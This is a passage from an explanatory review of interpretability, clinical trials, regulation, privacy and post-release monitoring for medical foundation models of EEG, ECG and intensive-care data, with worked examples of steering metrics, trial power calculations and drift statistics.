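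The researchers tested five concepts: abnormality, age group, sex, psychiatric medication and anti-seizure medication. To steer age, for example, the procedure is:

1. Train a linear classifier for age on the encoder's representations and take its direction, a concept activation vector.
2. Rank the SAE's features by how closely their directions align with it, ignoring the sign.
3. Calculate each feature's average activity in a target group, such as young adults.
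4. In a recording from an older person, set the top-ranked fraction *f* of the features to those averages. This is called clamping.
5. Decode the edited features into a representation, and score it with two linear probes, one for age and one for abnormality. The researchers train these probes before any clamping and then leave them unchanged.

They repeat the last two steps for values of *f* from 0 to 1 and plot each probe's AUROC. If the edit is selective, the target's curve falls well before the other concept's curve does. The measure is the area between them:

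Δ = ∫ [AUROC(other concept) − AUROC(target)] df

Clamping features in a random order could also damage one probe faster than the other. The researchers therefore subtract the average area for random orders:

excess selectivity = Δ(ranked order) − average Δ(random order)

The table gives invented AUROCs for an edit aimed at age.

| Features clamped | Age, ranked | Abnormality, ranked | Age, random | Abnormality, random |
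|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Half | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the points are joined by straight lines, the ranked curves enclose a triangle with an area of ½ × 0.30, or 0.15. The random curves enclose ½ × 0.04, or 0.02, so the excess selectivity is 0.13. If the ranked edit had also lowered abnormality to 0.59 at the halfway point, the ranked curves would have enclosed only 0.02 and the excess selectivity would have been zero, even though the edit would still have removed most of the information about age.

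Age prediction would probably worsen early regardless of the method's precision, because the researchers chose features that align with one linear age classifier and then measured age with another. The more informative result is whether abnormality can still be predicted. They also measured only one other concept for each target, which was age when the target was abnormality and abnormality for every other target. An edit could therefore score high while destroying the information about medication.

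### Steerable, entangled and weakly encoded concepts

SleepFM gave the best results. In the second and third of its three layers, the probes could detect both abnormality and age, and clamping could remove either one selectively. Anti-seizure medication was also steerable in LaBraM's last layer.

In REVE, linear probes detected abnormality well, but clamping the features most aligned with it was hardly more selective than clamping random features, possibly because REVE spreads this information over many features that also describe age. An auditor using only a linear probe would have concluded that both REVE and SleepFM represent abnormality well, and would have missed this difference in selectivity.

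All three models encoded sex only weakly, with AUROCs below 0.7. Steering had little information to remove, so the test was almost uninformative for sex. A low selectivity score is evidence of entanglement only if the concept could be read from the model before steering.

The worst failures are "wrecking-ball" interventions, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues' term for edits that degrade both the target and the other concept. This happened with psychiatric medication in SleepFM's first layer and with age in LaBraM's fourth. A developer who looked only at the target probe would think such an edit had worked, because the information about the target, such as age, would be gone.

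Age bias is hard to remove from a model that entangles age with disease. Suppose an encoder stores both in one number, which increases by 1 for old age and by 1 for disease. A healthy old patient and a sick young one then have the same value. Setting the number to zero removes information about both age and disease, and no other edit to that number can separate them. The developer would need another part of the representation that distinguishes the two patients, or new training data in which age and disease are less closely linked.

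Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues describe some concepts as impossible to suppress without corrupting others, but their experiments show only that this clamping method failed with these dictionaries. Another method might succeed. The choice of encoder and layer also matters, since age was steerable in SleepFM's later layers. Removing age completely could be a mistake, because slow waves that are normal in a young child's EEG can be a sign of disease in a waking adult.

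### Turning an edit back into brain waves

A doctor can't judge an edit to hundreds of abstract numbers, so the researchers trained a small network, the spectral decoder, to translate the models' representations back into frequencies. For each token, which covers about a second of EEG, it estimates the amplitude and phase of the waves at 64 frequencies. Its amplitude estimates explained 77% to 82% of the variance (R²) across the three models.

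In one example, the researchers steered an abnormal adult EEG towards normal by clamping 164 of the 1,024 features in SleepFM's second layer to the normal group's averages. The decoded spectrum initially had too much slow activity and a weak alpha peak. After clamping, it matched the normal range from 0.5 to 45 Hz. Some movement towards normal was inevitable because the new values came from the normal group, but the example shows that changing about a sixth of the features was enough. It also lets a neurologist check the result in a familiar form, the EEG spectrum.

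The decoder could not recover phase, meaning where each wave is in its cycle. A sharp spike forms when waves of many frequencies peak at the same moment, so nobody can tell a spike from a continuous mixture of the same frequencies by their amplitudes alone. Epileptiform discharges, many of which are spikes, appeared in 76% of the abnormal sessions, so the decoder can't display one of the main signs a neurologist would look for.

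Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues attribute this to pretraining that discards exact timing. That explanation fits SleepFM better than REVE or LaBraM. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (Lin, Wu and Jung, 2026) says that REVE learned to reconstruct the raw signal and LaBraM learned to predict codes representing both amplitude and phase. Fine-tuning may instead have removed the timing, or the small decoder may have failed to find it.

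The method has two other limits. Clamping a feature that seems to match a single concept may still cause wide damage, so a dictionary of such features doesn't guarantee precise control. Like other tests based on concept activation vectors, the method also covers only the concepts that researchers choose in advance. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) starts from a longer list, with 63 standard EEG measurements. It probes three models for each measurement and then erases that measurement, to separate what a model encodes from what it uses on five clinical tasks. This approach would still miss a fault outside the list.

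### Intensive-care features with a time window

Deterioration in intensive care can take hours and involve several measurements, whereas an ordinary SAE feature often describes a single token. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, built the time span and the set of measurements into each feature. For one window, a feature's activity at hour *t* is:

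a(t) = g(t) × max(0, Σ w(v) [r(t, v) · d] + b)

g(t) = exp[−(t − μ)² / (2σ²)]

The sum covers the variables *v* that staff measured in that hour. The model's representation of each measurement is *r*, the feature's direction is *d*, and the weights *w* are zero for most variables. The second line is a bell-shaped window. If its centre μ is hour 30 and its width σ is 4 hours, it multiplies the activity by 1 at hour 30, by 0.61 at hours 26 and 34, and by 0.01 at hour 42. Each feature can have up to four windows, which a small network places separately in each patient's record. A second network picks out the windows that matter most for the patient's prediction.

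The researchers tested the method on 28,626 stays in MIMIC-III and 46,140 in MIMIC-IV, using the first 48 hours to predict death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. To measure faithfulness, they took the chart entries that an explanation ranked highest, replaced each with the same patient's nearest value of that variable, and recorded how much the prediction changed. A larger change means the explanation had found entries the model depended on.

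| Model under study | Temporal Island SAE | Best other method | Random entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer on discrete tokens | 0.086 | 0.063 | 0.002 |
| The same transformer, pretrained | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.003 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| Bi-Axial Transformer | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.006 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.007 |

The new method was the most faithful on four of the five models. It failed on STraTS, which mixes information from different variables when it averages its representations. Yeo and colleagues describe only one of the five models as pretrained, so most of this evidence concerns task-specific networks rather than foundation models.

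They also checked whether the features made medical sense by having a language model label each one and four clinicians rate a sample of 30 labels. The average ratings were between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. So the sampled labels were plausible, but the clinicians couldn't tell from a label whether the network used the concept.

One of the study's experiments separates faithfulness from readability. Removing the restriction to a few variables per feature lowered the faithfulness score by 58% to 75%. Removing the time windows and the grouping by organ system hardly changed the score, but it made the features much harder to read. A measure of how closely each feature kept to a single organ system fell from 92% to 37%. Training had rewarded features for keeping to one system, so their doing so partly reflects the researchers' design rather than the network's own organisation.

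Written explanations had the same weakness. A language model compared 50 pairs of explanations, each with one based on the new features and one based on integrated gradients. It preferred the reasoning in the feature-based explanation in 33 pairs and in the other in 15. This advantage largely disappeared without the features' labels, so well-chosen medical words made the explanations more convincing, regardless of what the network had calculated.

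However, the features were fairly reproducible. Features from separate training runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with their counterparts, compared with about 0.3 to 0.4 in the ECG benchmark, although the matching methods may not be comparable. The dictionary from MIMIC-III also kept most of its faithfulness on later MIMIC-IV patients from the same hospital, with its score falling from 0.149 to 0.130.

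### Features in models of clinical events

*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) applied SAEs to FlatASCEND, a network with 14.5 million weights. FlatASCEND represents a patient's history as a list of events and predicts the next event and when it will happen. The SAEs turned each list of 384 numbers from the network into 3,072 features, with 16 active at a time.

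At the network's input, 46% of the features responded to just one kind of event, such as a particular laboratory result. By the sixth layer, only 0.5% did, and the average feature responded to about 30 kinds. One feature responded to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, a combination typical of sedated patients on a ventilator. Another combined high troponin, a marker of heart damage, with a raised white-cell count. But only 21% of the sixth-layer features reappeared when the researchers retrained the SAE with other random seeds, so they advise against relying on individual features.

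They also compared how well simple classifiers predicted death from the SAE's features and from the original, dense representation. At first, the sparse features seemed better for discrete outcomes such as death, and the dense representation better for continuous ones such as length of stay. The table shows why the claim about discrete outcomes should be treated with caution. INSPECT is an outpatient dataset.

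| Records used to predict death | SAE features | Dense representation | Simple event counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, whole stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| eICU, whole stay | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| INSPECT, whole history | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.767 |
| INSPECT, first year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

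A complete record contains comfort-care orders and other signs that staff already expect the patient to die, and detecting those signs is not forecasting. The study mentions leaving out the event that records the death for the simple counts, but not for the other two methods. They may therefore have received it, which would help explain AUROCs so close to 1. With only the early records, the dense representation did better than the SAE's features in all three datasets. In MIMIC-IV, the SAE's features also did worse than counting events, so splitting the representation into readable parts had discarded useful information.

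The advantage of dense representations for length of stay also comes from complete records. On INSPECT, dense representations explained 67% of the variance, compared with 13% for the SAE's features. When the researchers increased the number of active features from 16 to 128, the SAE's figure fell below zero, so its predictions were worse than predicting the average stay for everyone. The researchers interpret this pattern as specialisation, but a classifier with 3,072 inputs could also have overfitted.

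Their steering experiment used warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting and raises a laboratory value called INR. FlatASCEND had learned to generate higher INR values after warfarin. If certain features carry that association, removing them should weaken it. An obstacle is that an SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, so replacing the representation *h* with an edited reconstruction disturbs everything else as well. The researchers instead subtracted only the contribution of the chosen features:

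h(new) = h − Σ z(j) d(j)

Here *z(j)* is the activity of feature *j* and *d(j)* is its direction. If no features are removed, *h* stays unchanged. This approach reduced the background noise about 86-fold, but the effect never fell clearly outside the range for random sets of features, and in one of the four experiments it differed in direction from the random average. It is still unknown whether the chosen features carry the drug's effect.

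*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026) reports clearer structure in a model trained on MIMIC-IV. Some single features appear to match known clinical syndromes, and the model builds them from simpler features in earlier layers. The researchers tested these links by activation patching, which inserts an activation from one run of the model into another, and found measurable effects in later layers. Few of FlatASCEND's features survived retraining, so it would be useful to know whether a second SAE finds the same syndromes in this model.

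*TRAIL-UKB* (Antal, Csutora and colleagues, 2026) includes a useful check on whether a feature's name should be specific. Its model learned from the diagnosis histories of 502,383 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British research database. One feature is active at diagnoses of acid reflux in people who also have gastritis or duodenitis (inflammation of the stomach or upper bowel). These people account for 99.6% of its activity. The researchers calculated that they would account for only 31.2% if the feature responded to reflux with or without inflammation, which makes the more specific name credible.

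Steering was less precise. Adding the feature's direction raised the model's score for reflux in cases where reflux was the hidden diagnosis, as intended, but also in cases with other hidden diagnoses. Steering with the features for asthma and appendicitis had similar side effects. Of the features with enough data, 53% appeared in at least two of three SAEs trained on the same model.

### Has inspection led to a repair?

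The strongest argument for this work would be a case in which researchers found a previously unknown fault inside a physiological foundation model, repaired it and showed that the model then worked better at another hospital. No one seems to have published such a case yet, although several studies have completed some of these steps.

Antal and colleagues found a feature that responds mainly to an artefact, self-reported diagnoses dated 1 July. The database apparently fills in this date when people don't remember the exact day. Moving these diagnoses to 15 June switched the feature off every time, and moving others to 1 July switched it on in 91% of cases. A model that treated the date as real could learn a false seasonal pattern. The researchers did not report a fix or test whether the artefact made any prediction worse.

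Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, both found and corrected shortcuts that models had learned from four medical datasets. Their method looks for unusual examples or internal concepts, which a person then judges. It fits a direction to each suspected shortcut and trains the model to stop using that shortcut. Some of the shortcuts were real, such as plasters in photographs of skin, but the main one in the ECG data was a noise artefact that the researchers had planted. A planted fault is a fair test of whether the method works, but it doesn't show that the method would find unknown faults.

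Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, repaired models that read hospital discharge notes and predict death within 30 days of leaving. They trained an SAE on each model's representations and had a language model mark features that responded to formatting, such as separators and the blanks left by anonymisation. They then subtracted those features during fine-tuning, as Sainsbury and colleagues did. In the best case, this raised the AUROC from 0.832 to 0.858, while deleting the formatting artefacts from the text, without an SAE, gave 0.855. In some other configurations, subtracting the features lowered the AUROC slightly. All the notes came from one institution, so the study can't show whether the repaired models would transfer better.

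The closest case in physiological signals comes from Lin and colleagues, who found that differences between individual people dominated the representations of LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE in four small EEG datasets, and that fine-tuning made this worse. Testing on new people from the same dataset doesn't solve the problem if a stable personal trait happens to be more common among patients than controls, because the trait can also be more common among the new patients.

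Lin and colleagues then erased the directions that identified individuals. Where each person had recordings in both states, such as resting and doing mental arithmetic, this made classifiers 6 to 12 percentage points better at telling the states apart. They used a linear method rather than an SAE, and REVE still contained information about identity that a more flexible classifier could detect. In the Alzheimer's dataset, each person has one recording and one diagnosis, so erasing everything that identifies the person would also erase the diagnosis.

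## Clinical trials, approval, privacy and monitoring

A hospital can find out whether a model helps patients by comparing patients whose doctors use the model with similar patients whose doctors don't. This doesn't require understanding any of the model's features, but few researchers have done it.

### From past records to randomised trials

Most published results for these models come from retrospective tests, which compare a model's predictions on old records with what happened. These tests measure accuracy, but using them to estimate the benefit to patients requires further assumptions. NewYork-Presbyterian's *Can AI Detect Hidden Heart Disease?* estimates that doctors might have found about 2,000 more cases of structural heart disease if every patient flagged by the EchoNext model had had an echocardiogram. This assumes that flagged patients who were never scanned were as likely to have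 the disease as those who were, although doctors mostly scan people they are already worried about.

In a silent trial, the model runs on live patient data but staff don't see its output. This reveals practical faults that tests on old records miss, such as laboratory results that arrive too late to use, and shows how many alerts staff would get. Tuttle and colleagues' test of the Epic sepsis model had this advantage.

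Neither kind of test shows how doctors will use the output. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Abbaoui, Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 13 cardiologists looked for structural heart disease in 150 ECGs. They were right 64% of the time alone and 69% when they could see EchoNext's score, but EchoNext alone was right 77% of the time. The doctors evidently overruled some correct predictions, so the model's accuracy on its own overstated how accurate doctors would be when using it.

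A hospital can also test an alert by switching it on and counting deaths. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study of alerts that automatically called a rapid response team. Mortality was lower with the alerts, but unless patients were randomly assigned to be covered by them, other differences in care could be the reason.

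### The Taiwanese mortality trial

The most striking randomised result for an ECG model comes from *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a trial of 15,965 hospital patients under the care of 39 physicians in Taiwan. In the intervention group, a neural network used the ECG to estimate each patient's risk of death, and the physician received a report, with a warning if the risk was high. High risk meant above the 95th percentile of an earlier reference population. About 10% of the trial's patients exceeded this threshold, because patients in emergency departments and on wards are sicker than the reference population.

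Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group and 4.3% of the control group had died. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), meaning a 17% lower death rate. This is about one fewer death per 140 patients, or per 14 flagged patients if the warnings caused the whole difference. Patients with high-risk ECGs benefited most, with a hazard ratio of 0.69. High-risk patients in the intervention group also received more intensive care than those in the control group, as one would expect if the warnings had worked.

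The trial was rather small for the effect it found. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from *p₁* to *p₂*, each group needs about this many patients:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A trial would need about 12,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 4.3% and 3.6%. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 8,000, which lowers the chance to roughly 60%. Results that only just reach significance in a trial of this size tend to overstate the true effect. The figures for cardiac death are even less certain. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% of the intervention group and 2.4% of the control group died of heart disease, or roughly 2 people against 19. A fall of more than 90% would be extraordinary for any treatment, and even more so for a warning message.

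The trial compared the warning only with no warning, so a simpler warning might have worked as well. Lin, Liu and colleagues found that the network's score was most closely related to age, heart rate and an early-warning score that nurses calculate from vital signs. They say it is not yet clear how the alerts reduced deaths. Many of the researchers may also profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system buy the software. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the researchers randomised individual patients, so a physician could have had patients in both groups. If warnings about some patients made physicians more alert to the others, the trial would have understated the benefit.

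The network was an ordinary one trained on survival data, and nothing in the published description suggests a foundation model.

### Trials with other outcomes

Deaths are rare, so most researchers measure a more common outcome. The table shows six other randomised trials of software that reads ECGs. The figures come from *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 31 trials, from Abbaoui and colleagues, and from *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*.

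| Trial | Patients | What the software did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2021 | 22,641 | Flagged weak pumping in primary care | New diagnoses in 2.1%, against 1.6% |
| Taiwan, 2024 | 43,234 | Flagged infarctions with a raised ST segment | 82 minutes from arrival to treatment of the artery, against 96 |
| Nigeria, 2024 | 1,195 | Looked for weak pumping related to pregnancy | Found in 4.1%, against 2.0% |
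| Taiwan, 2025 | 13,631 | Flagged weak pumping in inpatients | 1.5 times the rate of new diagnoses |
| Taiwan, 2025 | 520 | Alerted doctors to atrial fibrillation | 1.85 times the rate of prescribing newer anticoagulants |
| UK, 2026 | 1,553,175 | Read a single lead and heart sounds through a stethoscope | No increase in diagnoses of heart failure |

Several of these are examples of opportunistic screening, in which software checks an ECG for diseases the ordering doctor was not looking for. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* compares this to radiologists checking a scan for every abnormality, whatever the scan was for. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested opportunistic screening in a trial of hospital inpatients, reported in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using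 electrocardiograms*.

An earlier diagnosis helps only if it leads to better treatment, and the evidence for that is thin. Of the 31 trials that Ong and colleagues reviewed, 22 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, but only three used death, a new vascular event or disease recurrence as that outcome. They rated seven trials as having a low risk of bias. Pooling four trials of ECG software, they estimated that it increased heart failure detection by a factor of 1.22 (confidence interval 0.70 to 2.14). Without the British trial, the estimate was 1.36 (1.00 to 1.85).

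### An accurate stethoscope that few doctors used

The British trial shows that a working model may not increase diagnoses. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomised 205 primary care practices. Doctors in 96 of them received stethoscopes that record 15 seconds of heart sounds and one ECG lead. Three approved algorithms check these recordings for weak pumping, atrial fibrillation and valve disease. After a year, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in these practices was 0.94 times the rate in the control practices, with a confidence interval of 0.86 to 1.02.

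The 96 practices had 701,933 patients but recorded only 12,725 examinations with the device, so it reached fewer than 2% of them. If the examined patients had been at average risk, about 30 would have been diagnosed with heart failure within a year without the device. Doubling that number would have added about 2% to the 1,342 cases in the intervention group, far too little for the trial to detect. One of the researchers told Medcalf (*AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*) that use declined in some practices because the device added steps and worked poorly with existing record systems.

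The manufacturer's announcement, Eko Health's *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026), led instead with the finding that doctors detected heart failure 2.3 times as often in patients examined with the device. But doctors listen to the hearts of people who are short of breath or have swollen ankles, and these people are more likely to have heart failure whatever stethoscope is used. This is a form of confounding by indication, which randomising the practices was meant to avoid. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, similarly contrasts early headlines about the trial with its randomised result.

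### Has anyone tested a foundation model this way?

Ong and colleagues' list of model types doesn't include a pretrained ECG encoder. Most of the trials used convolutional networks, which could have been pretrained, and ten had no reported model type. The first clear test may be HEART-AI, at the Montreal Heart Institute. According to Abbaoui and colleagues, it uses a version of EchoNext built with DeepECG-SSL, a self-supervised ECG model. Doctors see the model's scores for randomly chosen patients, and the researchers hope this will double the rate at which doctors diagnose structural heart disease within 90 days. A copy of the trial's registration on the website Syfrah lists January 2026 as the date for collecting the main data, but the results don't seem to be out yet.

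DAISEA-ECG, a related trial in primary care, is due to enrol 2,000 people and finish collecting its main data in January 2027, according to Biotech Hunter's *Deployment and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Software for Electrocardiogram Analysis and Management*. Both trials will also follow patients through Quebec's health databases to count heart attacks and other serious events. In Britain, patients are taking part in a trial of a tool that Imperial College London developed from 10 million ECGs and their reports (Wilkinson, 2026, *‘Superhuman’ AI tool could fast-track heart disease diagnosis from a routine ECG*).

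Intensive care is further behind. By November 2025, about ten randomised trials had tested AI or rule-based decision support in adult intensive care, and two had reported fewer deaths. In *Foundation models have yet to demonstrate feasibility, safety, or effectiveness*, a viewpoint in Critical Care Medicine, Moffett and Weissman (2026) argue that foundation models won't change this much. Researchers have published hundreds of machine learning models for intensive care, they write, but hospitals have used only a handful at the bedside and tested even fewer in rigorous trials. Foundation models may predict better and transfer more easily, but Moffett and Weissman don't think prediction and transfer were the main obstacles. The stethoscope trial supports this view, since its algorithms were accurate enough for approval and doctors still didn't use them much.

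Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Moffett and Weissman. A defender could point out that one obstacle is the cost of building and validating a separate model for every task and hospital, which a shared encoder could reduce. PULSE-ICU, for example, was adapted to a Swiss hospital using about 300 labelled stays. A shared encoder would make trials cheaper to start, but it wouldn't replace them. *Application of Foundation Models in Emergency and Critical Care*, a review of 49 studies, describes the evidence as mostly retrospective, with little testing at other hospitals or on future patients. Moffett and Weissman are therefore right about the state of the evidence, though the absence of trials doesn't show that the models would fail in one.

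### Approval for a stated use

Regulators approve a network only for stated uses. In the US, a company tells the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) what its device is for, who should use it and on which patients. Most ECG software follows a route called 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is as safe and effective as one already on the market for the same purpose.

Abbaoui and colleagues list four ECG products that the FDA cleared between October 2023 and September 2025, all to detect weak pumping of the left ventricle. Eko's works with a stethoscope, and Tempus's isn't for patients whose heart rhythm is set by a pacemaker. In 2026 the FDA cleared EchoNext for six kinds of structural heart disease, according to NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance*. Shryock (2026) reports that EchoNext's developers used over 700,000 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms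 and tested it on more than 500,000 patients.

A company with 20 tools built on one encoder would therefore need evidence for each tool's purpose, although it could reuse much of the technical documentation. Zero-shot use fits the approval system worst, because nobody can test every query that a user might put to a model like ECG-CLIP or ICareFM. A company would probably have to limit the product to a fixed set of queries. Abbaoui and colleagues note that approval procedures are designed for static algorithms with specific tasks, and expect this to cause even more trouble for AI agents that order tests or schedule scans.

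None of the cleared ECG products is publicly described as a foundation model. The published EchoNext is a supervised network, so its clearance doesn't establish whether the self-supervised version in Montreal would be cleared. Imaging is slightly ahead. In February 2025, the company Aidoc announced FDA clearance of a rib-fracture detector built on its own foundation model. The clearance covered only rib-fracture detection, not other uses of the foundation model.

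### What regulators ask to see

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely on it. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses a medical image or a physiological signal, so an ECG model is still a device however well its output is explained. A model that uses only patient charts might qualify in principle, but a doctor can't review a risk score based on hundreds of unnamed numbers. The FDA's 2022 guidance also excluded urgent alarms, because they leave no time for review. The agency relaxed parts of that guidance in January 2026.

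Developers can get the FDA's permission in advance for some updates by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make, how they will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, they can make those changes without a new application. A plan could cover yearly retraining on data from new hospitals, but generally not adding a new disease, because that would change the device's purpose. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024. In separate draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that companies describe their model and training data, report performance by patient group and explain how they will monitor the product.

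Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs a diagnosis or treatment usually needs assessment by an outside organisation called a notified body. The AI Act classes such devices as high-risk and adds duties to document the training data, keep automatic logs, allow human oversight and give hospitals enough information to interpret the output. The 2024 text applied these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027, but the EU has moved to delay them by up to a year.

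Neither system requires a company to explain what its network represents internally. The AI Act comes closest, because it lets a notified body demand access to the trained model, including its weights, after exhausting every other reasonable way to check that a device complies. The notified body would then face the difficulties described earlier, such as features that disappear when researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder. A company could still submit an inspection of the network's internals as supporting evidence, for example to show that a classifier ignores the make of the ECG machine. But a regulator could more easily judge a test on recordings in which the link between the machine's make and the diagnosis is reversed.

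### Recognising a patient from an ECG

Removing a patient's name from an ECG leaves the shape of the waves, which depends on the person's heart and its position in the chest. Someone with a named recording, perhaps from a smartwatch, could run it through an encoder and search an anonymous collection for the closest representation. Some pretraining makes this easier, such as that of Cavarra and colleagues, who trained their encoder to match ECGs from the same patient. Lin and colleagues found that differences between people dominated the representations in three EEG models.

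A large database gives patients some protection against being identified from their ECGs. MIMIC-IV-ECG has almost 160,000 patients, so an encoder that wrongly matched one stranger in 1,000 would return about 160 false matches alongside the right person. But an attacker who also knew the person's sex, approximate age and one unusual diagnosis might narrow these down to a single record. Hospitals should therefore protect stored representations as carefully as the recordings. Even after the original ECG is deleted, a linear probe can estimate the patient's age and detect atrial fibrillation from its representation.

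A separate risk is that the model memorises its training data. In the mildest form of attack, membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was used in training. This can be sensitive if, for example, all the records came from a heart failure clinic. The attacker measures how well the model reconstructs or predicts the record, since models often do better on data they were trained on. Suppose the attack flags 30% of the people in the training set and 25% of similar people outside it. If equal numbers of each are tested, only 55% of the flagged people were in the training set. The attack could still identify a few patients almost every time, typically those with rare diseases or many recordings. CSFM's training data, for instance, had an average of 36 segments from each intensive-care patient but only one ECG from each Brazilian patient.

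Extraction is a more serious attack, in which the attacker gives a generative model part of a patient's history to get it to produce the rest. In 2025 a team led by Sana Tonekaboni at MIT published a set of tests for this and tried them on a public model of health records. Memorisation is hard to distinguish from ordinary medical inference. A model can add insulin to the record of a patient with diabetes from what it has learned about the disease, but if it adds a rare diagnosis unrelated to the prompt, it may have memorised that patient. The team found that the risk of a leak grew with the amount the attacker already knew. An attack that needs a dozen exact laboratory results is of limited use, because anyone who has them probably has the rest of the record too.

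Developers can lower these risks by capping the number of recordings per patient, keeping the decoder private and limiting how often outsiders can query the model. Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee. In its simplest form, it requires that for any possible trained model:

P(model, with the patient's data) ≤ e^ε × P(model, without it)

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, including one person makes any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, so the finished model reveals little about whether that person took part. Developers achieve this by limiting each patient's influence on every training step and adding random noise. This worsens performance mostly on rare conditions, because restricting what the model can learn from one patient also restricts what it can learn from a group of only ten.

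### Monitoring after release

Once a model is in use, a hospital needs records that let it distinguish changes in its patients from faults in the software.

| What to log | What a change can reveal |
|---|---|
| Device, leads present, signal quality and missing values | New equipment, loose electrodes or new routines |
| Scores and number of alerts | Different patients or a broken data feed |
| Whether staff saw each alert and what they did next | Alarm fatigue or declining use |
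| Treatments and outcomes | Loss of calibration |
| Versions of the encoder, classifier and threshold | Which update came before a problem |

Changes in the inputs and scores appear within days. A common summary is the population stability index, which compares the share of scores in each range now, *a*, with the share at the start, *e*:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Analysts often treat a distribution as stable if its population stability index is below 0.1. Suppose the share of patients a model flags rises from 10% to 15%. With just two ranges, flagged and not flagged, the index is 0.05 × ln 1.5 + (−0.05) × ln(0.85/0.90), or about 0.02. That counts as stable, although staff are getting 50% more alerts. A hospital should therefore track the number of alerts directly.

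Changes in outcomes take longer to detect. If a model forecasts 30 deaths in a month, chance alone can easily move the count by five or six in either direction. A true death rate one-fifth higher than forecast would produce about 36 deaths, which no one could distinguish from chance variation. Over a year, the same rate would produce 432 deaths against a forecast of 360, and chance would account for only about 19 of the 72 extra deaths.

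A successful model can spoil the data for its own retraining, as in the simulation by Akhil Vaid and colleagues. Suppose 100 patients have a forecast risk of death of 40%, and the alerts lead to treatment that saves half of those who would have died. Only 20 die, so the model appears to overestimate risk. If developers retrain it on these data, it learns that the same warning signs mean a risk of 20%. The new version may then issue no alerts for such patients, and if they go untreated as a result, 40 of the next 100 will die.

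Recording each alert and treatment helps, but it doesn't remove confounding by indication. Randomly withholding the alert from a small share of patients, as the Taiwanese trial did for its control group, is a cleaner way to estimate the risk without alerts. This is easy to defend while nobody knows whether the alert helps, but much harder once a trial has shown that it saves lives. Developers may then have to rely on increasingly old data from the original control group.

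### Updating a shared encoder

Updating a shared encoder can break unchanged tools that depend on it, even when the new encoder is just as good. Retraining can change how the representation's coordinates encode information without losing any of it. For example, if the old encoder represents a patient with atrial fibrillation as (2, 0), a classifier with weights (1, 0) gives a score of 2. If the new encoder represents the same patient as (0, 2), the classifier gives a score of 0 and misses the arrhythmia.

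When developers update a shared encoder, they have to refit every classifier that uses it, reset each classifier's threshold and recheck its calibration. They also have to recompute stored representations, and any sparse autoencoder trained on the old encoder no longer applies. Tools with their own fine-tuned copy of the old encoder keep working, but they retain its faults. For example, if the update was meant to restore faint P waves that the old encoder lost, each of those tools needs a separate repair.

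The safest way to update a model is to keep the old version running while the new one runs silently beside it, and to compare their decisions for each patient, in each tool. Two versions that are each right for 90% of patients can disagree about as many as 20% of them, so comparing average accuracy is not enough.
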